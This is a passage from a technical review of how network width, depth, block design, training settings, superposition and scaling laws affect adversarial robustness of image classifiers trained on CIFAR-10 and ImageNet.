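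### Removing capacity near the output

The WideResNets in these experiments have the same number of residual blocks in each of their three stages, such as five in WideResNet-34-10. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is a good arrangement. They set each stage separately to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations against PGD on CIFAR-10.

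Parameter count was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and those with around 20 million differed by about 6 points. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It reached about 54% robust accuracy with 22 million parameters, while the standard network reached about 52% with 46 million and ranked 45th. The five best networks all had at most three blocks in the last stage.

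Narrowing the last stage worked about as well. Reducing its width multiplier from 10 to 4 left 17 million parameters and also gave a robust accuracy of about 54%. Removing the stage completely made the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one, so it still needs some capacity there. Removing blocks from either of the earlier stages lowered robustness.

The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in parameters, because a block performs about the same amount of arithmetic in any stage. The network with 9, 7 and 1 blocks has half as many parameters as the standard network but needs about 13% more arithmetic, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15. Narrowing the last stage to 4, however, reduces the arithmetic by a little over a quarter.

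Huang and colleagues then scaled all three widths of the narrowed network together:

| Width multipliers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 PGD steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

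Size still helps, but mostly among the smaller networks. The last sixteenfold increase in parameters adds only 1.3 points of robust accuracy, compared with 3.8 points of clean accuracy. The network with 4.27 million parameters is slightly more robust than WideResNet-34-12, which has 66 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 53.09% under the same attack.

The largest reshaped network in the table has about as many parameters as WideResNet-34-12 and is 2.3 points more robust against 20 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the advantage is only 0.85 points, or 1.6 when both networks are trained with TRADES. The reshaped network also performs about twice as much arithmetic, because its first two stages are much wider. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how best to use a fixed number of parameters, but not a fixed amount of computation.

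Huang and colleagues also applied the same rule to a network designed by DARTS, an automatic search method. This cut the network from 6.58 to 2.53 million parameters and raised its robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 54.23% to 55.01%. The smaller network also had higher robust accuracy than WideResNet-34-12, which is about 26 times as large. Its lead shrank to about half a point under a stronger 100-step attack, but even a tie would show that parameter count poorly predicts robustness across architectures.

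### Why the last stage might matter

Huang and colleagues explain their results by a tradeoff between capacity and smoothness. They prove that for a network with random Gaussian weights, the expected Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where n is the number of layers, hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. If the weights keep the same typical size, doubling every width multiplies each factor by √2. Extra layers multiply the bound again whenever their factors are above 1.

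The assumption about the size of the weights matters because the usual initialization makes σ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the effect of width on each factor. The formula is also only an upper bound, and it applies to random networks rather than trained ones. It is therefore weak evidence that wider networks are less smooth in practice.

For each test image, Huang and colleagues used PGD to search for the largest change in a trained network's output relative to the change in its input, and then averaged the results. Shrinking the last stage lowered this average, and fewer labels changed under attack. Shrinking the first stage made the blocks in that stage smoother, but not the whole network.

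When Huang and colleagues narrowed the second stage, the whole network became smoother but its robust accuracy did not improve, so smoothness alone is not enough. The smallest network in the scaling table also had a very low measured Lipschitz constant, but its clean accuracy was 7.5 points below that of the largest. Capacity in the early stages and smoothness near the output may both be necessary, though these experiments don't prove that smoothness is why a smaller last stage helps.

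### Better blocks at the same size

Two years later, Huang, Lu and colleagues studied both the internal design of the blocks and their number in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained more than 1,200 networks and repeated each experiment several times with different random seeds, which makes the small differences they found more trustworthy.

A basic residual block, the kind in ordinary WideResNets, consists of two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, applies its 3 by 3 filters to the smaller set, and expands the channels again. Huang, Lu and colleagues also split the 3 by 3 convolution into parallel branches and fed the outputs of some branches into others. They added a small module that rescales each channel, and a connection that bypasses this module.

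They tested these changes in a very large network, with 11 blocks per stage and a width multiplier of 16. Its size stayed between 262 and 270 million parameters, and the amount of computation changed by at most 2%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 56.78% to 60.48%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.51% to 86.55%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 4.1 points and clean accuracy by 3.3.

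In both cases, robust accuracy gained more than clean accuracy, without a meaningful increase in size. On CIFAR-10, the gain is larger than Gowal and colleagues got by using about seven times as many parameters, although the two papers used different attacks. In one of the paper's plots, a network with the new blocks is roughly as robust as the largest ordinary WideResNet but has about a seventh of its parameters.

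Some design rules from ordinary training failed here. The module that rescales channels usually improves ordinary image classifiers, but its standard form lowered robust accuracy by about half a point, and it helped only with the bypass. Basic blocks worked better in small networks and bottleneck blocks in large ones, so an experiment that uses basic blocks at every size may underestimate what large networks can do.

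For a fixed amount of arithmetic, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, as in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues. Huang, Lu and colleagues put the best ratio of depth (in blocks) to width (as a multiplier) at 7 to 3. By this measure, WideResNet-70-16 is much too wide, with 11 blocks per stage and a multiplier of 16. However, they cite an earlier paper by Mok and colleagues that found no clear relationship between a network's width and depth and its robustness.

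The best network from this work, which combines the new block with the scaling rule, has 147 million parameters and reaches 61.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without additional training images. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison is 60.07%, from a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Because the results come from different papers, training details may account for some of the one-point difference. The controlled tests of individual blocks are better evidence that architecture matters. The reduction is also mainly in parameters rather than computation, because the scaling rule divides a fixed amount of computation between depth and width.

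### Is the gain larger for robust accuracy?

A larger network could have higher robust accuracy simply because it classifies more images correctly to begin with. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives a rough check. If a network classifies 80% of the test images correctly and 40% under attack, half of its correct answers survive. The table applies this to the smallest and largest adversarially trained networks in each experiment:

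| Experiment | Change in size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 times as wide | 79.4% → 87.3% | 43.7% → 45.8% | 55.0% → 52.5% |
| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet | 152 to 638 layers | 62.1% → 67.2% | 42.2% → 46.7% | 68.0% → 69.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 alone | 7 times the parameters | 84.9% → 87.2% | 50.8% → 53.2% | 59.9% → 61.0% |
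| Gowal and colleagues, additional images | 7 times the parameters | 90.9% → 92.1% | 58.4% → 61.1% | 64.2% → 66.4% |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 64 times the parameters | 80.6% → 88.1% | 50.9% → 55.4% | 63.1% → 62.8% |

The attacks differ between rows, so only the changes within each row are comparable. In every experiment the larger network has higher robust accuracy, which supports the claimed trend. But the surviving share changes by at most 2.5 points, and it falls in two of the five rows. Most of the benefit of size seems to be a general improvement in accuracy that persists under attack.

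This check can understate how much robustness a larger network gains. The images that only a large network classifies correctly are probably difficult ones, close to the boundary between classes and easy to attack, so they lower the surviving share even if the network has become more robust on all the others. Testing for this would require following the same images across networks of different sizes, which can't be done with these averages.

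A comparison closer to Mądry and colleagues' original claim is between the effect of size on robust accuracy after adversarial training and its effect on clean accuracy after ordinary training. Only two of the experiments include both numbers. On CIFAR-10, extra width added 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 2.5 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, extra depth added 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 0.5 points of clean accuracy. The claim that robustness needs disproportionately large networks therefore depends heavily on the ImageNet result and on the collapse of the tiny MNIST networks.

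There was no such collapse on CIFAR-10. The narrow network of Mądry and colleagues reached 43.7% robust accuracy with roughly half a million parameters, and the smallest network in the scaling table of Huang, Wang and colleagues reached 50.9% with about a million. If there is a size below which adversarial training fails completely on CIFAR-10, it is smaller than any these experiments tested.

### Compute, training length and tuning

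Larger networks also used more computation. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, WideResNet-28-10 reached its best validation accuracy after an hour and a quarter, and WideResNet-70-16 after four hours. Training the smaller network for longer would probably not have made it as robust as the larger one. When they doubled its training from 200 to 400 passes through CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell slightly, from 50.80% to 50.16%, even with early stopping. Using 16 PGD steps per training image instead of 10 raised it from 50.80% to 51.31%, a gain of about a fifth of the difference between the smallest and largest networks on the grid.

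Other improvements require even less computation. Averaging the network's parameters over many training steps raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 to as much as 52.31%, slightly above that of WideResNet-40-15 without averaging. TRADES raised it to 51.91%. A small network trained with such techniques can therefore match one several times larger trained without them. Gowal and colleagues also found that large networks benefit from these techniques, so the techniques don't remove the advantage of size.

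Differences in tuning between network sizes are the hardest problem to rule out. Rice and colleagues found that a PreActResNet-18's best robust accuracy during training varied from 49.0% to 54.0% depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. This 5-point range is wider than the 3.5-point difference they measured between a PreActResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10.

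The best training settings may also change with size. When Gowal and colleagues trained with additional images, lowering the learning rate in a few large steps worked better for WideResNet-28-10, while lowering it gradually worked better for larger networks. Huang, Wang and colleagues cite work in which wider networks needed stronger regularization. If researchers choose settings on a medium-sized network and use them for every size, the smallest and largest networks may do worse than they could.

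## Experiments on why size matters

Researchers have taken measurements inside trained networks to test two explanations of how size affects robustness. The first involves local smoothness, or how little the output changes when the input changes slightly, and it helps explain why extra width sometimes adds little robustness. The second involves interference between the features a network stores, such as "has fur" or "has wheels", and it suggests why a robust network might need extra width.

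### Correct and stable

A network classifies an image robustly if it labels the image correctly and no change within the radius alters that label. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues measured these two conditions separately. They defined perturbation stability as the share of test images whose label stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. Stability alone does not make a network useful, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

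They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 to minimize

$$\text{clean loss} + \lambda\,(\text{loss under attack} - \text{clean loss})$$

where λ sets the strength of the robustness penalty. With λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, which leaves ordinary adversarial training. TRADES has a similar penalty, usually with λ = 6. The table shows their TRADES results against 20 PGD steps at 8/255, first with the usual λ and then with the best λ for each width:

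| Width multiplier | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the widest network was 8.6 points more accurate on clean images than the narrowest but 2.1 points less stable. Its robust accuracy was no better than that of the network half as wide.

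Some of the lost stability comes from higher accuracy. In the narrowest network at λ = 6, about 91% of the misclassified images were stable, compared with 63% of the correctly classified ones. This is probably because the attack pushes images away from their correct label, and the network already gives misclassified images a different label. A wider network makes fewer of these stable mistakes. If both percentages had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered stability to 66.9%, slightly below the 67.25% measured.

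With ordinary adversarial training there was also a real loss. Stability fell from 66.5% to 61.6%, while the same calculation predicts a fall to only 64.9%.

### Why wider networks may be less smooth

Wu, Chen and colleagues explain the drop in stability by the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss function within the attacker's radius. For a fully connected network with H layers of m units, they prove that this slope is at most of order √(mH). Making the network ten times as wide therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

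The proof assumes that the weights stay very close to their random starting values and that the first and last layers don't change. It also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that wide networks are steeper. For direct evidence, Wu, Chen and colleagues recorded the largest gradient over ten attack steps while training WideResNets, and this gradient was generally larger in wider networks.

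This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which sets a lower limit on the steepness of networks that fit noisy labels. A wide network can end up with a steeper solution even when a smooth one exists. However, *The Price of Robustness* found that wider networks trained without attacks were generally more stable, as measured by the average distance to the decision boundary. The effect of width therefore seems to depend on the training method and the measure of stability.

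### A stronger penalty for wider networks

The remedy is to raise λ with width. For the widest TRADES network, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. At the best λ for each width, all three networks had almost the same stability, about 72%, and differed mainly in how many images they classified correctly.

Tuning λ had a larger effect on ordinary adversarial training. With λ = 1, making the network ten times as wide raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, from 47.99% to 50.12%, the same gain that Mądry and colleagues found. With the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points, from 49.24% to 55.78%. The original CIFAR-10 experiment, which in effect used λ = 1 for both networks, may therefore have understated the benefit of width by several points. The 6.5-point estimate may also be too low, because the best λ for the widest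 network was the highest one tested.

Trying many values of λ on a wide network takes a lot of computation. Wu, Chen and colleagues instead tune λ on a thin network and record the ratio of its clean loss to its robustness penalty. While a wider network trains, their program raises λ when the penalty is too large to match this ratio and lowers it when the penalty is too small. On WideResNet-34-10, this method chose a λ of 16.43 and reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, including the time spent tuning the thin network. Testing six values by hand took 192 hours and reached 56.43%.

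Under AutoAttack, the network with an automatically tuned λ had 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. The two networks also used different learning rate schedules, so λ may not account for the whole difference. On CIFAR-100, raising λ increased the widest network's robust accuracy under PGD from 30.48% to 32.98%.

### Width, depth and starting weights

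Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, argue that the √m bound is too pessimistic for very wide networks. They study how much a random change to the input alters the output on average. For fully connected networks whose weights stay close to a standard random start called He initialization, they prove that this average sensitivity is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

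where d is the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. As the width m grows, the first term rises and then falls towards zero. Ignoring constants, it peaks at m = H³/2, which is 32 units for four layers and 500 for ten. Width therefore hurts in narrow networks, helps in wider ones and eventually stops mattering. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer.

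The effect of depth depends on the initialization. ReLU units remove about half of the signal's energy at every layer, and He initialization compensates by doubling the variance of the weights. With He initialization, extra layers make the network more sensitive. The older LeCun initialization has half the variance, so each layer multiplies the sensitivity by about 0.71, and six more layers reduce it eightfold.

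However, LeCun initialization may not make predicted labels any harder to change, because it also shrinks the differences between class scores that an attacker must overcome. Zhu and colleagues also point out that deep networks with this initialization are difficult to train.

When a two-layer network starts with very small weights that change a lot during training, the bound improves steadily with width, but it covers only the early part of training.

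These results are weak evidence about adversarial robustness, because a random change is much less harmful than an attack, as in Nakkiran's first task, and because the experiments used ordinary training. They do show that making a network wider or deeper doesn't always affect its smoothness in the same way, even within one family of networks.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three or more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when most features are absent from most inputs, because the overlapping features then rarely occur together.

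For example, suppose a layer with two units stores evidence for cat along the direction (1, 0), for dog along (0, 1) and for truck along (0.71, −0.71). The network scores each class by taking the dot product of the layer's output with that class's direction.

For an image with a dog score of 1, a cat score of 0.8 and no truck evidence, the network outputs 0.8 for cat and 1 for dog, and correctly classifies the image as a dog. If an attacker adds only 0.2 of truck evidence, the outputs become about 0.94 for cat and 0.86 for dog. The network then classifies the image as a cat, although the dog evidence is still the strongest.

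The attacker does even better by changing all three, which requires a total change of just over 0.1. If the three directions were perpendicular, adding truck evidence would not affect the other scores. The attacker would then have to make the cat evidence actually exceed the dog evidence, which takes a change of 0.14 and also changes the correct answer.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement above with one where the third direction is (0.71, 0.71). In the second arrangement, truck evidence raises the cat and dog scores equally, so it can't change the classification from dog to cat.

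### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues first measured the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled, and it rose closely in line with the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

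Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition, using networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both, but the trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the number of features per dimension can't fully explain robustness.

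The account makes a simple prediction about width. If the number of features stays the same, a wider layer can store them with less overlap. A robust network that has to avoid overlap therefore needs more width than an ordinary network with the same features. Stevinson and colleagues tested a version of this with toy classifiers, and found these robust accuracies:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
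|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With eight classes in two dimensions, 11.1% of the network's answers withstood attack, compared with 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced a true adversarial example, because every change that altered the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

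The prediction is less certain in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to store more features as well, and if they do, extra width may not reduce the overlap.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, for instance, also lowered the score for horse and raised it for ship. The overlap between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the CIFAR-10 network's inserted layer had two dimensions for ten classes (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). In ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

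However, reducing the overlap did little for robustness. Going from two dimensions to ten raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a PGD attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. The result is also evidence against overlapping class directions as the main cause, because ten dimensions have room for ten perpendicular directions and the attack still changed about 85% of the correct answers. Overlap in earlier layers may matter more, but this experiment did not vary it.

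A wide layer may also use few of its dimensions. In a 384-dimensional transformer with no narrow layer, 29 dimensions or fewer held 95% of the variation in the outputs. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced this to 6 dimensions and made the interference pattern much clearer. A network's nominal width is therefore a poor guide to how much its features overlap.

The evidence for adversarially trained image classifiers is indirect. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. They measured how well a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's outputs using a few features at a time, could reconstruct those outputs. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks might also ignore fine texture and so have simpler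 outputs, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Research from 2026 challenges the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in one model have a single main role, though some have several. Its authors include Lewis, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition.

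All three studies examine language models, so their findings don't directly apply to the image classifiers discussed here. They also don't rule out interference. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running state. Two neurons can each have one clear meaning and still add overlapping vectors. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, each block has 1,536 neurons whose vectors have only 384 dimensions, so many of these vectors must overlap.

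*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, reports on versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata found their neurons understandable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The interference account explains the need for width by assuming that a small network has to pack unrelated features together, and this finding undermines that assumption. However, the essay's evidence is about what neurons represent, not whether less overlap makes a network more robust.

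### Where the explanations disagree

If a network is widened without changing λ, it should become less stable if Wu, Chen and colleagues are right, but more stable if interference is the main problem and the network stores the same features. Their results allow a rough test, using only correctly classified images to exclude stable mistakes. From the narrowest network to the widest, the share of these images that were still classified correctly under attack rose from 62.7% to 63.8% with TRADES at λ = 6, but fell from 62.1% to 58.5% with ordinary adversarial training. This slightly favours the smoothness explanation, but the wider networks may also have stored more features.

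Huang, Wang and colleagues found that narrowing the last stage made networks both smoother and more robust. This also fits the smoothness explanation better than the interference one, but it isn't strong evidence against interference, because the narrowed stage still had 256 channels for ten classes.

The interference account also predicts that adding classes at a fixed width lowers robustness, while the smoothness account makes no direct prediction. Qian and colleagues found that merging CIFAR-10 classes raised robustness, as the interference account predicts, but Sanyal and colleagues found that training on finer classes made a network more robust. Only the interference account predicts which unrelated classes an attack will disturb, and the experiments on vision transformers support this prediction for the last layer.

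A better test would be to adversarially train networks of several widths, tune λ for each, and measure smoothness and overlap in the same networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied width but did not measure overlap, while Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition in adversarially trained image classifiers of only one size.

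## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and its amount of training data. Comparing a few networks can show that larger ones are more robust, but a scaling law also estimates how much robustness a given increase in size adds, whether using the same computation to train on more data would add more, and at what point the gains stop.

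Most scaling laws use power laws, in which every tenfold increase in a quantity such as network size shrinks part of the loss by the same factor. In the main formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, the part of the loss that depends on network size is 6.69/N^0.24, where N is the number of parameters. This part is 0.140 for 10 million parameters, 0.080 for 100 million and 0.046 for a billion. Each tenfold increase removes about 42% of what is left, so it lowers the loss by less than the one before.

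### Fitting a law to robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, using TRADES and ten PGD steps per image. They wanted the networks to see almost every image only once. CIFAR-10 has just 50,000 training images, so they used synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

They made seven synthetic datasets of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 if they match. The best dataset had an FID of 1.65, and the worst, which came from a model that took only five steps per image, had one of 35.54. Training runs used 5 to 100 million images, but runs on three of the datasets used at most 30 million.

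They then fitted this formula to the networks' losses on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, and D is the number of training images. The first term is the cost of a limited network and the second is the cost of limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Since image quality also matters, B and E change with the FID. With the fitted constants, the formula becomes

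$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise the last term, which limits what any network can achieve. They also make the middle term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

A linear fit converts the loss L to robust accuracy, which equals 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. This is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy against AutoAttack. According to the formula, growing a network from 10 million to 100 million parameters adds about 4.5 points, and growing it to a billion adds another 2.6.

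Bartoldson and colleagues kept two of the datasets out of the fit, and the formula still predicted the results on them well. The formula fitted poorly when they included the worst dataset, so they also tried a more complicated one that covers all seven datasets. A third method used only the best result at each level of compute. All three methods led to similar advice about network size.

Using the same TRADES penalty of 5 for every network may have understated the value of size, because Wu, Chen and colleagues had found that wider networks need a stronger penalty.

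### From a budget to a network size

Training takes about 7,822·N·D floating-point operations. Language models have a similar rule with 6 in place of 7,822. Most of the difference comes from convolution, because a WideResNet applies each weight at an average of about 145 positions in an image. The rest comes from the attack, which multiplies the computation in each training step by nine.

The rule makes it possible to find the best network for a given budget. Take the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023, which has 267 million parameters and saw about 100 million images. Its budget was

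$$7822 \times 267\ \text{million} \times 100\ \text{million} \approx 2.1\times10^{20}$$

operations. The same budget pays for any network and dataset with the same product N·D, such as half the parameters and twice the images. The loss is lowest when a further 1% of parameters would reduce it by as much as a further 1% of images. For images with an FID of 1.65, this happens at about 93 million parameters and 287 million images. These figures use the published constants, which are rounded. Bartoldson and colleagues' own calculation led them to a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which can train on about 340 million images for the same cost.

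They trained this network and also a larger one with a bigger budget. The table breaks down the loss that the formula gives for each network, assuming an FID of 1.65:

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Loss from size | Loss from data | Remaining loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
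| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

The predictions are very close, even allowing for the difference between the two attacks. Limited data hurt the 2023 network more than limited size did, so a network less than a third as large could beat it by 0.9 points.

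The networks also differed in their training data. The 2023 network was trained about twice on each of 50 million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues had 300 million available from three generators. The formula predicts a gain of only 0.4 points from rebalancing size and data, so the greater variety of images may account for some of the remaining gain.

In the main formula, the best network size and the best number of images both grow roughly with the square root of the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. This holds only for good synthetic data. With the worst dataset, the method based on the best results gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger network. Someone who cares more about the compute needed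 to run a network than to train it can choose a smaller one and train it for longer.

These results support the claim that larger networks are more robust, and they quantify the trend. They provide little evidence about whether robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does, because Bartoldson and colleagues didn't fit a comparable scaling law to ordinarily trained networks.

### Where the curve levels off

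With perfect synthetic images and no limit on network size or data, the loss falls only to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator available, the limit on robust accuracy is about 84%.

Even approaching 90% would take a very large amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the compute used to train their best network. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024. Their constants imply a network with roughly 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion perfect synthetic images.

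The 90% figure is much less certain than the predictions in the table. The straight line that converts loss to accuracy comes from networks with accuracies below about 75%, and it must bend at some point, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. The more complicated formula has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%.

The lower limit on loss is also partly an assumption. The main formula puts it at 0.56 for one of the better datasets, but the method based on the best results has no term for remaining loss and predicts a loss of 0.50 on the same data at 10²⁵ operations. Nobody has trained a network large enough to tell which is right.

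### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent explanation of the limit by examining the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and said each time whether they were confident. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

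Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The human figure is very close to the limit of the scaling law.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the participants chose the same wrong class as the network. For instance, the attack gave one cat the features of a bird. In the other 61%, no object was clearly visible. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

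The study is stronger evidence that a limit exists than that the limit is 90%. It tested only three people, who knew CIFAR-10 well but mislabelled some of the original images. Judging by how much their accuracy fell after the attack, at least 3 of the missing 9.5 percentage points come from images they would have mislabelled even without the attack.

The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. AutoAttack would produce different images against a different network, perhaps with a different share of invalid ones. The close match with the scaling law may therefore be partly a coincidence.

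Invalid images may also affect training. In one example, ten PGD steps of the kind used in training changed an image of a horse into one that people could take for either a horse or a dog. A network trained to call this image a horse is learning from a doubtful label, and extra capacity would only help it fit that label more closely.

### A more sceptical estimate

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about compute in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, including WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of PGD steps, the length of training and whether the training data included a million synthetic images.

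They divided the range of training compute into 19 parts, took the most robust network in each, and fitted a single power law in which robust accuracy is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.01. Under this fit, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%.

This curve describes their training setup better than it describes adversarial training in general. By the cost rule above, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues used roughly 34 times as much compute as a WideResNet-70-16 in Debenedetti and colleagues' longest training setup. The power law predicts that this would add about 2 points, but the actual difference was nearly 14. Compute alone doesn't explain the difference, because Bartoldson and colleagues also had hundreds of times as many synthetic images. But a curve fitted without such data can't predict the effect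 of adding it.

Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. Their version of one published WideResNet-70-16 had 59.92% robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their power law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Some of Debenedetti and colleagues' results agree with the later work. They trained a second model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings, and the most useful predictors were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic data but mattered less with it, while size mattered more. They noted that compute was also more useful with synthetic data. They state that ordinary training benefits much more from compute than adversarial training does, but their experiments did not include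 ordinary training.

### Is the real shortage data?

A lack of data could explain many failures that people attribute to small networks. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, no matter how large the network is. In their example, two classes follow bell curves centred on opposite points in d dimensions. A single training example is enough for accurate classification, but for a fixed attack radius, robust classification takes about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

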